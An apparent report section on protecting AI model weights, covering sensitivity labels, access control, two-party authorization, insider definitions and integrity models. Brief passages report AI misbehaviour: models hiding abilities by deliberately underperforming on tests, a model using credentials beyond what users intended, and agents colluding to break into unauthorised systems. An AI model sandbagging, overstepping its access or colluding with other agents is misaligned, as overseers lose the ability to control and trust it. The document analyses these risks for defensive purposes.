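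Anthropic classifies its models by what they can do, using AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The two levels in use in February 2026 differed mainly over chemical and biological weapons. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both on sale to the public, but at different levels. Anthropic kept Opus 4.6, which had high levels of knowledge in those fields, under ASL-3, which included real-time conversation filters, vetting of users exempted from the filters, and controls against theft of the weights. Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker in those fields and stayed under the less extensive ASL-2.

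This is closer to what a label on weights should measure, because it is based on the harm a thief could do. But it leaves out commercial loss, which FIPS 199 would include. A model that writes excellent software and knows little biology might belong in the lower tier and still be worth billions to a competitor. A developer could give such a model a separate rating for commercial value and apply the stricter of the two sets of controls.

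### Models that nobody has tested yet

A doctor who reads a positive HIV test knows immediately that the result is sensitive, but a developer learns what a model can do only by testing it, and by then the weights have existed for days or weeks. Training also produces many checkpoints that nobody will ever test thoroughly.

It is safest to choose a provisional label before training starts. The developer can estimate how capable the finished model might be from its size, its data and the results of earlier models, then give every checkpoint the highest label that model could plausibly need. Anthropic did something similar with a finished model in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution before establishing that the model needed them. A label that is too high inconveniences researchers for a few weeks, which is less harmful than a low label that may let somebody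 copy poorly protected weights, because raising the label afterwards can't undo the copying.

It's probably simpler to label the whole training run than to exempt the earliest checkpoints. Those checkpoints are hardly more useful than random numbers, but somebody would have to decide when the exemption ends, and a mistake could have serious consequences.

A model's sensitivity label can be wrong even after testing. Evaluators might miss an ability because they prompted the model poorly, or the model might hide one by deliberately underperforming. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 wasn't good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence from its tests. That judgement has to be made again for each stronger model, whereas hospitals don't have to check medical test results for this kind of deception.

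A model's abilities can also grow after it is tested. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues pointed out that techniques applied to a finished model can greatly improve it at low cost. A model that deserved a moderate sensitivity label last year may therefore deserve a higher one now, even if its weights haven't changed. Developers should retest old models when new techniques appear.

### Versions, copies and product names

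Most models are related to other models, so a sensible default is to apply the high-water mark to a model's ancestry. Each new version inherits the highest label of anything that went into it, including the data, until somebody tests it and finds a reason to change the label.

Fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous than the original, for example by adding specialist knowledge or removing its tendency to refuse. Anthropic assessed a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals separately from the version it sold. The label a fine-tuned model inherits from the original should therefore be a minimum, and the developer should raise it when the fine-tuning is obviously meant to add such knowledge or remove refusals.

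Some methods of fine-tuning leave the original weights alone and save the changes in a small extra file, called an adapter. An adapter is nearly useless without the original model, so its sensitivity label has to depend on whether other people already have that model. If the original is free to download, the adapter is all a thief needs, and a thief could copy out a 50 MB adapter in less than a minute even with outbound transfers capped at 1 MB per second.

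A model compressed to 4-bit weights needs the same sensitivity label as the original. It arguably needs stricter limits on outgoing data, because its smaller size makes it easier to steal.

A distilled model is harder to classify because its weights are new. It may be far weaker than the model it learned from, so if distilled models permanently inherited the original's label, many harmless small models would fall under the strictest controls. Testing can determine the right label, provided the developer keeps the inherited one until the tests are finished. If a rival distills the model, the new model has no label, regardless of the original's.

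Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one set of weights. A developer that labeled its models by product name might reasonably give the more heavily filtered Fable 5 a lower label, and so leave a copy of Mythos 5 poorly protected. Labels therefore need to be assigned to the weight file rather than the product. A developer can find identical copies by comparing their hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. It can still apply different access rules to the two services, because those rules depend on the filters as well as the weights.

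### Public text and curated training data

Combining harmless documents can produce a sensitive one. Under US Executive Order 13526, officials may therefore classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items don't. For example, a list of supply deliveries might reveal where a military unit is going, even if every delivery note is public.

Training data can become sensitive in a similar way. A developer may start with web pages that anyone can read, then remove most of them, correct others and choose how often each kind appears in training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude raw datasets from the know-how they want to protect, but include new methods of cleaning and selecting data. The selection rules need a confidentiality label, as does a finished dataset from which a competitor could work out those rules, but the original pages do not.

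A collection can also be dangerous because of its subject. A developer might remove papers on making viruses more infectious so that its model won't learn from them. The list of removed papers would then be a reading guide for somebody who wants to do harm, so it needs a higher sensitivity label than any paper on it.

Private records complicate classification further, because a model can memorise some of its training data. Under the inheritance rule, weights trained on patient files would start with the same sensitivity label as those files.

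### Lowering a label

Unlike many secrets, weights have no set date when they stop being sensitive. A bank's plan to buy a competitor stops being secret when the bank announces it, and US officials who classify a document normally have to set a date or event for its declassification. With weights, a developer can lower the provisional label if tests show that it was too high or if models with the same abilities become freely available.

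The second reason needs care. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues measure a technique's "shelf life" by how long it stays useful and how long somebody else will take to discover it, and both measures also apply to a model. But they note that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to create them, so a competitor could still learn from an outdated model how the developer builds its newer ones. The person who lowers the label should check for this, and shouldn't be the researcher who wants easier access.

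Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't make them confidential again because it can't recall the copies. Their confidentiality rating under FIPS 199 becomes "not applicable", but integrity still matters because people who download the model need to know that they have the real one. The developer can still protect unpublished checkpoints, the rules for selecting training data, and any later versions.

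The difference between a leak and publication is more formal than practical. Under Executive Order 13526, an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify a document, and governments have reasons for this, such as not wanting to confirm that the document is real. A developer might briefly keep the sensitivity label on leaked weights for the same reason, but after thousands of people have downloaded them, the label mostly restricts the developer's own staff.

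### Know-how in code, documents and conversation

Labeling by sensitivity assumes that there is a file to label, but a developer's techniques may be recorded in several files or in none. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documentation and in its writers' memories. Because a thief could get the recipe from any of the three, the researchers decided against matching particular controls to particular kinds of technique.

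Researchers held a workshop in May 2025 and consulted 20 experts, who considered human sources the biggest threat, including employees who reveal information in casual conversation. Some of the most valuable ideas are also among the easiest to repeat. The experts thought that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that modern language models depend on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Such a leak would matter because better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

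The report's security levels for this know-how run from 1 to 5, like those for weights. Level 2 relies on an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it. Level 3 adds formal labels, watermarks, project codewords and file tags that restrict copying. At level 4, the operating system separates compartments, so even an administrator in one can't read files in another. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several projects, so this rule could prevent some of the work that the labels are meant to protect.

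AI assistants can accidentally bypass sensitivity labels. If a coding assistant can read the whole codebase, it may show an engineer material from a project they aren't permitted to see. In Bell-LaPadula terms, it reads at a high level and writes at a low one. Each assistant therefore needs the same permissions as the person using it, or each compartment needs its own copy of the assistant.

Spoken information is the hardest kind to label, and a criminal case at OpenAI involves an alleged attempt to record it. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper around September 30, 2026, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at the company since July 2025, with intercepting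 or trying to intercept oral communications. The complaint says he had no authority to attend meetings in the room, which often covered unreleased research and product plans.

Alfozan is not charged with stealing trade secrets, and the allegations against him remain unproved. A court held him in custody after his arrest on October 9, then allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, quotes a defence motion saying that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports a further allegation that investigators found dozens of recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts. The government has asked a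 judge to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave the hearing date as December 3.

Researchers told DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. This is reasonable, but stricter file permissions would not have prevented someone from recording a meeting. If the allegations are true, the engineer recorded authorized people discussing information that had not yet been written down and labelled. A company can instead classify the room as sensitive, ban outside devices, block unused ports and search it regularly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place device and port hardening at level 3, but a ban on external devices in secure research areas only at level 4, where they expect security to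 interfere much more with daily work.

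## Who may read the weights: roles, least privilege and two-party authorization

Once a weight file has a sensitivity label, somebody has to decide which people and programs may open it. Hospitals and banks mostly base this decision on a person's job. A nurse can open patients' files, for example, but loses that access if she moves to the finance office. An AI developer can use the same system without changing its rules, but a single permission may expose much more than it would at a hospital or bank.

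### Permissions that belong to jobs

Under discretionary access control, whoever controls a file decides who else may open it, as in most office file-sharing. In *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992), NIST researchers Ferraiolo and Kuhn argued that this was wrong for many civilian organisations because the staff who use the information don't own it. A hospital lets a doctor prescribe medicine, but the doctor can't pass that authority on to a nurse. They proposed that administrators should attach permissions to jobs and that individual users should not be able to share them.

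Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out the idea mathematically. Their basic model has a set of users, a set of roles and a set of permissions, with two relations that connect them:

UA = the pairs (user, role) that record who holds each role

PA = the pairs (permission, role) that record what each role may do

A role has to link the user to the permission:

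user u may exercise permission p only if, for some role r, (u, r) is in UA and (p, r) is in PA

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 nurses who each need the same 50 permissions. If it grants them person by person, it has 50,000 grants to keep correct. With a nurse role, it has 1,000 user-to-role assignments (UA) and 50 permission-to-role assignments (PA). When a nurse leaves, an administrator deletes one user-to-role assignment.

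The model also includes sessions, in which a user who holds several roles can activate only the ones a task requires. An engineer with a role that permits copying weights can leave it inactive while fixing a web page. The "only if" in the rule lets an organisation add further conditions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn gave the example of a trainee who holds the supervisor role but may use only some of its permissions.

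Role-based access control became a US industry standard in 2004, according to NIST. One of RAND's lists of security controls recommends restricting access to AI model weights by role and privilege.

Roles make it easier to follow the principle of least privilege but don't guarantee it, because, as Sandhu and colleagues pointed out, a security officer can set up roles that violate it. If a developer lets a single "researcher" role load every model, the system will enforce that bad policy. Sandhu and colleagues also argued that listing a role's members should be about as easy as listing its permissions. For weights, the developer needs to be able to list everyone who can load a given file, including people whose permission comes from a forgotten role.

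### Access that depends on circumstances

Attribute-based access control uses facts about the user, the data and the situation instead of relying on a role alone. A hospital's rule might be:

allow if the user is a nurse, the patient is on the user's ward, the user is on shift, and the computer belongs to the hospital

The nurse role alone would let her open the same files from a café at three in the morning. The attribute rule prevents this, but it depends on more information being correct. If the staff rota is out of date, the system may lock out a nurse who has just agreed to cover for a sick colleague.

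*Understanding Attribute based Access Control*, a survey of the method's use in electronic health systems, describes it as efficient and effective for fine-grained control. An organisation can combine it with role-based control, using roles to limit what a person may ever do and attributes to check whether they may do it now. Anthropic listed role-based access and "context-aware access controls" among its protections in May 2025.

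### Break-glass access in hospitals

Neither method can predict every patient's care, so hospitals often let staff override the normal rules in an emergency. This is known as break-glass access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes the usual conditions: the clinician must give a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it afterwards.

The method depends on emergencies being rare enough for somebody to review each one. Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, tested this with the access logs of a hospital whose record system relied heavily on such exceptions. They found that staff used the override too often and too widely for it to count as an exception. The log was also too large, and the stated reasons too uninformative, for a search for misuse to be practical.

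*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patients' records by authorising themselves. About 45 percent of the system's users had done so. These figures may come from the same logs as the earlier finding, so they don't necessarily confirm it.

Most of these staff were probably doing their jobs. If nearly half of users need an emergency procedure, the ordinary roles most likely don't fit the work. But when overrides are this common, it is harder to detect a clerk who uses one to look up a neighbour out of curiosity. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* reports that celebrities and politicians are thought to be frequent victims, though it calls the evidence for widespread misuse anecdotal.

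Staff also get around the rules without using the official override. *Workarounds to Computer Access* found that security workarounds were the norm in health care, went unnoticed in most settings, and were often taught by staff to each other as correct practice. The access staff have in practice can therefore be quite different from what a hospital's carefully designed roles allow.

An AI developer should find it easier to manage without an override, since a delay rarely endangers anyone. If a server fails at night, an automatic program can reload the model without giving anyone a copy. But exceptions can accumulate at a software company too. In May 2025, Anthropic included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" in its plans. It gave no number, so outsiders can't tell whether the exceptions involved only a handful of old systems or were closer to the Norwegian hospital's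 problem.

### How much one permission exposes

A hospital can limit a nurse's access because she needs few records for her work. If she looks after 30 patients in a hospital with 100,000 files, she can do her job with access to 0.03 percent of them. An engineer who loads a model, however, needs all of its weights. The table compares several kinds of access, using the hypothetical 2-terabyte model from earlier.

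| Access | What misuse could expose |
|---|---|
| Nurse's ordinary role | 30 of 100,000 files, or 0.03% |
| One use of break-glass access | One more file, or 0.001% |
| Permission to load the weights and send data out freely | The whole model |
| Permission to run any code on the weights, with output capped at 1 GB a month | 0.05% of the full file each month |
| Permission to send questions and receive answers | None of the weight file directly |

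Large models run on many chips, each holding part of the weights, so an attacker who controls one server may get only part of them. But the person who starts the job has permission to load all the weights.

Least privilege can still limit who uses this permission, when, from which device and through which software. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that only approved company devices could log in to systems containing weights, and that people with privileged cloud accounts had to authenticate again every hour. The systems also rejected requests for sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials were valid. RAND's SL2 measures require staff to use a hardware security key for each sensitive interaction, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds.

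Session time limits protect weights only if the system also limits outgoing data, because a fast connection can carry a whole 2-terabyte model in less than an hour. With a cap of 1 megabyte per second, a thief with an hour-long session can copy about 3.6 gigabytes, or less than 0.2 percent of the model.

### Using the weights without reading them

The limit on software probably does the most to offset the breadth of the permission. Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed a similar limit for banks. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects an error both need to read and change the same files. If the bank let both of them read and edit those files directly, the teller could make corrections too. So Ferraiolo and Kuhn defined a permission as a "transaction", a particular procedure tied to particular data. The teller may run the deposit procedure, and the procedure changes the file.

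A developer can likewise let staff use a model without letting them read its weights. At SL3, RAND would require every authorised user to go through software that makes copying harder, and it suggests a different design for each kind of work.

For ordinary use, the software accepts text and returns only the model's output. Fine-tuning requires more access, for which RAND proposes two interfaces. The first takes a numerical form of the input, runs it through the model and returns the results of the final layer. The second runs the calculation backwards, taking numbers that represent how the final results should change and returning numbers that represent how the input should change. Trusted researchers could build many training methods from these two operations without opening the weight file.

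The developer has to check these interfaces carefully, because harmless-looking functions can leak the weights. If a program returns any single weight on request, an engineer can call it repeatedly until he has them all. RAND also warns against letting researchers supply their own measures of error, because an engineer could easily use one to extract the weights. At SL4, RAND would have the developer slightly alter numerical outputs before releasing them, since a patient attacker might use exact values to learn about the model.

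Some research can't be done through a narrow interface. RAND noted that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives its users full access to the weights. For such work, RAND offers two alternatives, the server with capped output described earlier and an isolated network that researchers can use freely in a room where they may not bring in or take out electronic devices. The room suits research that needs the most flexibility, but it costs more and is hard to provide for hundreds of people. It also depends on guards finding every hidden device, which may get harder as devices shrink.

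An interface that lets people use a model without reading its weights can still be used by the wrong person. The contractors who misused an Anthropic key in April 2026 never reached any weights, so controls on the weight file would not have stopped them. The company could end the unauthorised use by cutting off access, which it couldn't have done with a stolen copy. Least privilege should still have applied to the key. A data-labelling firm rarely needs a key that works for several models, and a key that expired each day would have been useful for much less than two weeks.

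### Confidential computing

A software interface doesn't help much against someone who controls the computer it runs on. The server has to decrypt the weights to use them, and its administrator might be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and keeps its contents encrypted or isolated from the rest of the machine, including the administrator's software.

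RAND specified that, to secure weights, the protected area must generate an encryption key and never release it. The developer encrypts the weights with that key, so a stolen copy of the file is useless outside the area. The area must run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the answer, and has no function that could return the weights or the key.

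RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was an important next step, despite disagreeing a lot about other strong measures. But in mid-2024 RAND judged that the technology wasn't ready for production on the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most large models. The versions then available for GPUs had no protection against physical attacks, so somebody who could open the server and attach equipment to it might still get the weights. RAND's SL4 design requires that protection, which developers couldn't yet buy.

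That verdict is more than two years old, and chipmakers have had time to improve their products. But even a perfect chip would leave some problems. Auditors might miss a flaw in the signed code. Researchers who change their code every hour can't easily wait for a signature each time, so the method suits chatbots better than experiments. Customers also still receive the model's answers, which a rival can use for distillation.

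### Two-party authorization

Some people will still need fuller access to the weights, for example to convert them for new hardware. Banks have long divided powerful permissions between people, so the clerk who requests a large payment can't also approve it.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguished a static and a dynamic form of this rule. Under static separation, a clerk who is allowed to request payments can never approve any. Dynamic separation lets a clerk do both, as long as she never approves her own request. This is more flexible, but the system has to check her identity as well as her role.

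Two-party authorization for weights usually resembles the dynamic form. In the system Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key and state a reason. A second person must approve the request at the time, and the permission then expires automatically. Anthropic still listed the control in February 2026, for weights and "other sensitive resources". RAND's SL3 measures are stricter about copying the full weights, requiring several people to approve each copy, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

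A simple calculation shows what the second person adds. Suppose that each authorised person has a probability *p* of being compromised in a given year, either because a thief controls their account or because they have decided to help one. If there are *n* people and the risks are independent:

probability that at least one is compromised = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

probability that at least two are compromised = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

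A thief needs one compromised person if there is no second approver, and two if there is a second approver who never makes a mistake. The table uses *p* = 0.1 percent, an invented figure, and the three group sizes that RAND suggests as limits at SL3. The last column assumes that an honest colleague approves half of all bad requests.

| People with access | At least one compromised | At least two compromised | Thief succeeds if colleagues approve half of bad requests |
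|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% | 1.0% |

For 100 people, a reliable second approver cuts the risk by a factor of about 20, more than the developer would gain by reducing the group to 20 people who can each act alone. Doing both makes more sense, because a group one-fifth the size is about 25 times less likely to contain two compromised people.

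The result is sensitive to *p*. If each person's risk is 1 percent, a group of 100 has a 26 percent chance of containing at least two compromised people, and a group of 20 has a 1.7 percent chance. A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to target its staff should probably assume an individual risk of at least 1 percent.

The assumption of independence is also optimistic. A flaw in the software on every employee's laptop could compromise 50 people in one night. A 1 percent chance of that each year would add more risk than the 0.46 percent in the table. Collusion also breaks the assumption, because a dishonest engineer won't pick an accomplice at random. He may ask a close friend, or a junior colleague who finds it hard to refuse him.

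The developer can make collusion harder by having the system choose the approver. If it picks randomly among the other 99 people, a dishonest engineer's one accomplice has about a 1 percent chance of being chosen for any request. Repeated requests would improve the odds, but they might also attract attention. Random choice doesn't help if the engineer controls the approval software or can add himself to the list of approvers, so the developer has to restrict changes to that software as strictly as access to the weights.

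Routine is probably a more common problem than collusion. An approver who has seen 500 honest requests has little reason to study the next one. Anthropic reported a similar effect among employees who use its coding assistant, which usually asks before it runs a command the user hasn't already allowed. This check appeared weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task, probably because almost all the commands were harmless. People may take more care over releasing a model's weights, since that is more serious than approving a coding assistant's command. But if colleagues approve half of bad requests, two-party authorization removes only about half of the risk (last column of the table), and less if a thief can try several colleagues.

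A developer's security team could test how carefully approvers review requests by sending them fake access requests with poor reasons. RAND's SL2 measures include a similar test, in which the security team sends fake phishing emails to its own staff. If approvers accept many of the fake requests, the developer needs fewer requests, more informative reasons or different approvers. The simplest way to reduce requests is to move routine work to interfaces that don't expose the weights.

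### How many people should have access

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some strongly asserted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls sharply, for instance to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND didn't report how many experts took each side.

The case for cutting the number of people with access is strongest against a patient attacker with a large budget. Each extra person gives the attacker someone else to bribe, threaten or trick, and the company can watch and vet 20 people far more closely than 500. At SL3, RAND would have everyone with access to the weights go through extensive screening every six months, so each extra person adds to the time spent on screening.

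There are practical reasons to give more people access. A model in service needs experts available at night, on weekends and during holidays. Twenty people divided into three shifts make fewer than seven per shift on average, and each two-party authorization requires two of them. Researchers outside the group would have to wait for its members or give up some experiments. A small group may also become worse at checking itself, because the same few colleagues approve one another's requests every day.

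RAND's limits on the number of people with access at SL3 depend on the kind of access. Up to 100 people may run any code with capped output, 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. The public can use the model through its normal interface. RAND thought better interfaces could greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity.

This is a sensible way to settle much of the dispute, because the experts' single number covers permissions that carry very different risks. A researcher whose output is tightly capped would need decades to remove a usable copy, so there is much less reason to exclude her than someone who can copy the file immediately. Limiting the ability to copy to the low tens of people seems both achievable and justified, since a developer rarely opens a data centre.

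### Who counts as an insider

None of these numbers include people who can reach the weights without asking for permission. Most AI developers rent at least some of their computers, so a cloud company's technicians may have physical access to the machines that store the weights.

Anthropic's May 2025 security policy covered attacks by "corporate espionage teams" but excluded "sophisticated insiders", those with lasting or temporary access to systems that process weights. Anthropic promised strong protection against "basic" insiders, who have no such access, but the policy didn't define "insider".

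Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that this left Anthropic in breach of its own policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, he reasoned, that company's staff could redirect traffic to a machine of their choice, alter the access records and extract the weights from memory. He argued that the policy should cover espionage teams at cloud companies as it does other espionage teams. He also cited Anthropic's paper on protecting models in use, and said that most of the measures it described were not yet standard in data centres.

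Habryka didn't consider such a theft likely. He gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies has a capable team, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. These are one person's guesses, and he offered no case of a cloud company stealing a customer's model. His main complaint was that Anthropic had promised a protection in its policy that it probably didn't have.

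Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also thought the scenario was outside the policy. He considered it natural to count partners' staff with authorised access as insiders, and cited a US government definition that he read as supporting him. He also doubted that executives at these companies would approve such a theft, at least until AI became far more capable.

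The disagreement partly came from the phrase "access to systems that process model weights". Habryka estimated that it covered 2,000 to 3,000 people if it included cloud companies' staff, whereas he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky had been thinking only of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and he didn't believe thousands of people at partner companies had that access. He said he wasn't sure why the policy used the broader wording. On his reading, a technician who can log in to a machine that processes the weights but has no permission to read them isn't a sophisticated insider, so the policy promises protection against her. He guessed that extracting the weights would be quite hard for her, but he wasn't confident.

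Habryka seems right about the wording. Most readers would not expect "insider" to include another company's executives, and a policy that excludes an attacker should identify that attacker clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer version, but Anthropic's February 2026 report still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". It is harder to judge whether Anthropic was in breach, because that depends on protections at its partners that it won't describe. In May 2025 it did say that partners had to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, protections against insiders and approval of model deployments.

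RAND's approach avoids some of the argument over whether a supplier's staff count as insiders, because its rules apply either way. At SL3, it would give no third-party service access to the weights, and it would require any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the developer.

The definition also affects the earlier calculation. If 2,500 people could each steal the weights alone, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 92 percent. The true risk is surely much lower, because most of those people could not extract a model by themselves. But two-party authorization doesn't protect against any of them, because it controls only people who submit a request, and a technician who opens up a server doesn't submit one. To stop that technician, the developer has to rely on guards, the cloud company's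 own checks and confidential computing that withstands physical attacks.

### AI agents as account holders

Developers now have to decide what access to give AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The mathematics of roles doesn't need to change. In 1996, Sandhu and colleagues noted that a "user" could be an intelligent autonomous agent, although they wrote about people for simplicity.

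An AI agent often works through the account of the person who started it. If an engineer may load weights, an assistant running under her account may be able to load them too, even if she only asked it to fix a spelling mistake. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had, in very rare cases, used credentials in ways the user hadn't intended. Only some of the company's coding agents ran in confined environments.

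Rare misbehaviour matters more when a company runs many agents and they are good at getting around restrictions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during security testing cooperated and broke into systems they were not authorised to use. A developer should therefore plan for an agent that seeks extra permissions, as it would for a dishonest employee.

The developer can start by giving each agent its own account, with a role for the task and credentials that expire when the task ends. The agent then cannot use the engineer's other roles, much as she cannot use roles she has not activated in a session. The developer should also prevent agents from granting permissions to each other, since a group of them could otherwise combine permissions to gain access that no single agent was meant to have.

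An AI agent makes a poor second approver for another agent's request. Two-party authorization depends on the two parties' failures being largely independent, but two copies of a model have the same weights and probably the same faults. If a message tricks one copy into requesting access to the weights, a similar message may well trick the other into approving it. A different developer's model would be more independent, though models trained on similar data may share some weaknesses. For direct access to the weights, at least one approver should be a person, and preferably both.

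However, people can't carefully approve every action of a thousand agents. If each agent made ten requests a day, 20 approvers would each have to review 500 a day, or about one a minute for eight hours. The developer has to design the agents' work so that they rarely need approval. For example, an agent that runs fine-tuning experiments can submit its jobs through an interface that people have already reviewed, without having permission to load the weight file.

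## Who may change the weights: integrity rules and change control

People who can't read a model's weights may still be able to change them. A contractor who writes fine-tuning examples never opens the weight file, but her examples alter the numbers in it. Anyone whose web page ends up in the training data also alters them, though usually very slightly. An inference server, by contrast, has to read all of the weights but never needs to change them. A developer therefore has to grant read and change rights separately, much as a hospital lets a nurse read a prescription that only a doctor may edit.

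Most work on securing weights, including RAND's 2024 security levels, has been about theft. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 security standard around theft too, but some of its controls also help prevent improper changes to the weights. Change management, for example, should make any such change harder to slip in.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that companies and government pay too little attention to integrity. Outages cost developers money, so market pressure already protects availability, and RAND has written a framework for confidentiality, but nobody has written one for integrity. The paper divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should reveal most sabotage. Subversion can be much harder to find, especially if it is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears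 only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### Biba's rules for untrusted inputs

The need for separate rules on reading and changing data predates AI. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Ken Biba wrote for the US Air Force, gives the example of a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency, so almost nobody should be able to change it. A single label can't meet both requirements, because a low label would let too many people edit the routes and a high one would stop ordinary programs from reading them.

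Biba's solution was a second label for integrity, much like the separate integrity rating in FIPS 199. He proposed several sets of rules. The strict version, which according to Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, is what people usually mean by the Biba model, turns the Bell-LaPadula rules upside down:

reading allowed only if: file's integrity level ≥ reader's integrity level

writing allowed only if: writer's integrity level ≥ file's integrity level

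The writing rule stops an untrusted program from editing the route database. The reading rule stops a trusted program from opening an unreliable file, because the program might copy an error from the file into the database. Biba compared direct tampering to an attack with a knife, and tampering through bad inputs to poison hidden in food.

Training a language model breaks the reading rule. The training program must be highly trusted because it writes the weights, but most of the text it reads was written by strangers. The strict rules would therefore prevent any developer from training on the public web.

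Biba also described a looser "low-water mark" policy, in which a program may read anything but its integrity level drops to that of the least reliable file it has read. In one variant, the files it changes drop too, so weights trained on the web would have the same integrity level as the least reliable page in the training data. Biba thought this variant unsuitable for a computer system because everything might fall to the lowest level, and the policy would only reveal improper changes, not prevent them. The low rating would still be fairly accurate for a model trained on unchecked web pages.

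The looser policy suits inference better. When a server reads a customer's message, its integrity level falls to the customer's. It can still answer the message but can no longer write to the weight file, which inference doesn't require.

### Clark and Wilson's approved procedures

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had favoured confidentiality because the military needed it, while businesses cared more about integrity. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their alternative as separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", which are changes that people can make only through an approved procedure.

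The Clark-Wilson model has two kinds of program. A transformation procedure changes protected data, and someone must certify in advance that it always keeps valid data valid. A verification procedure checks whether the data is currently valid. The system keeps a list of which person may run which procedure on which data, and the person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

A bank branch shows how this works. The branch opens with $10,000 in cash. One customer pays in $540, but the teller types $450, and another customer withdraws $200. At closing time, the verification procedure applies a simple rule:

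opening cash + deposits − withdrawals = closing cash

The ledger gives 10,000 + 450 − 200 = $10,250, but the drawer contains $10,340. The teller finds the deposit slip and sees her mistake. She can change the ledger only through a correction procedure that requires the account, the amount and the slip. A supervisor compares the slip with the request and approves the request. The procedure then adds a new entry of $90 and leaves the wrong one in place, so anyone can later see what happened. The check now gives 10,000 + 450 + 90 − 200 = $10,340, which matches the drawer.

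The check can't catch every error. If the teller had credited the right amount to the wrong customer, the totals would still agree, and the bank would have to rely on the supervisor or a customer's complaint to find the mistake. But the check is easy to do, anyone can repeat it, and it compares the ledger with something outside the computer. A hospital that doubts the blood type in a patient's file can likewise check it against a new blood sample.

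Clark and Wilson also allowed for untrusted inputs, such as what a customer writes on a form. A procedure that accepts them must turn them into valid data or reject them. This rule is more practical for an AI developer than Biba's ban because it permits training on web text that has passed a check, though it is difficult to find a check that works.

### Reviewing code and signing files

Software companies already control changes to code in much the way Clark and Wilson proposed. Suppose an engineer wants to change how a training program selects its data. She submits the new lines with a digital signature that ties them to her account. The system shows a colleague which lines differ, runs automatic tests, and blocks the change from the main version until the colleague approves it. This two-party authorization works well when the reviewer can understand what has changed.

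An attacker could also leave the reviewed code alone and tamper with the machines that turn it into a finished program. Hackers did this to SolarWinds, a maker of network software, which then signed the altered program and sent it to thousands of customers as a normal update. Investigators discovered the attack in 2020.

The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework addresses this kind of attack. At build level 1, the developer must keep a record of how it built the program. Level 2 requires a dedicated build service that signs the record. At level 3, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the people who write the build instructions. An AI developer can apply these requirements to its training code, the software that serves the model, and the settings of each training run.

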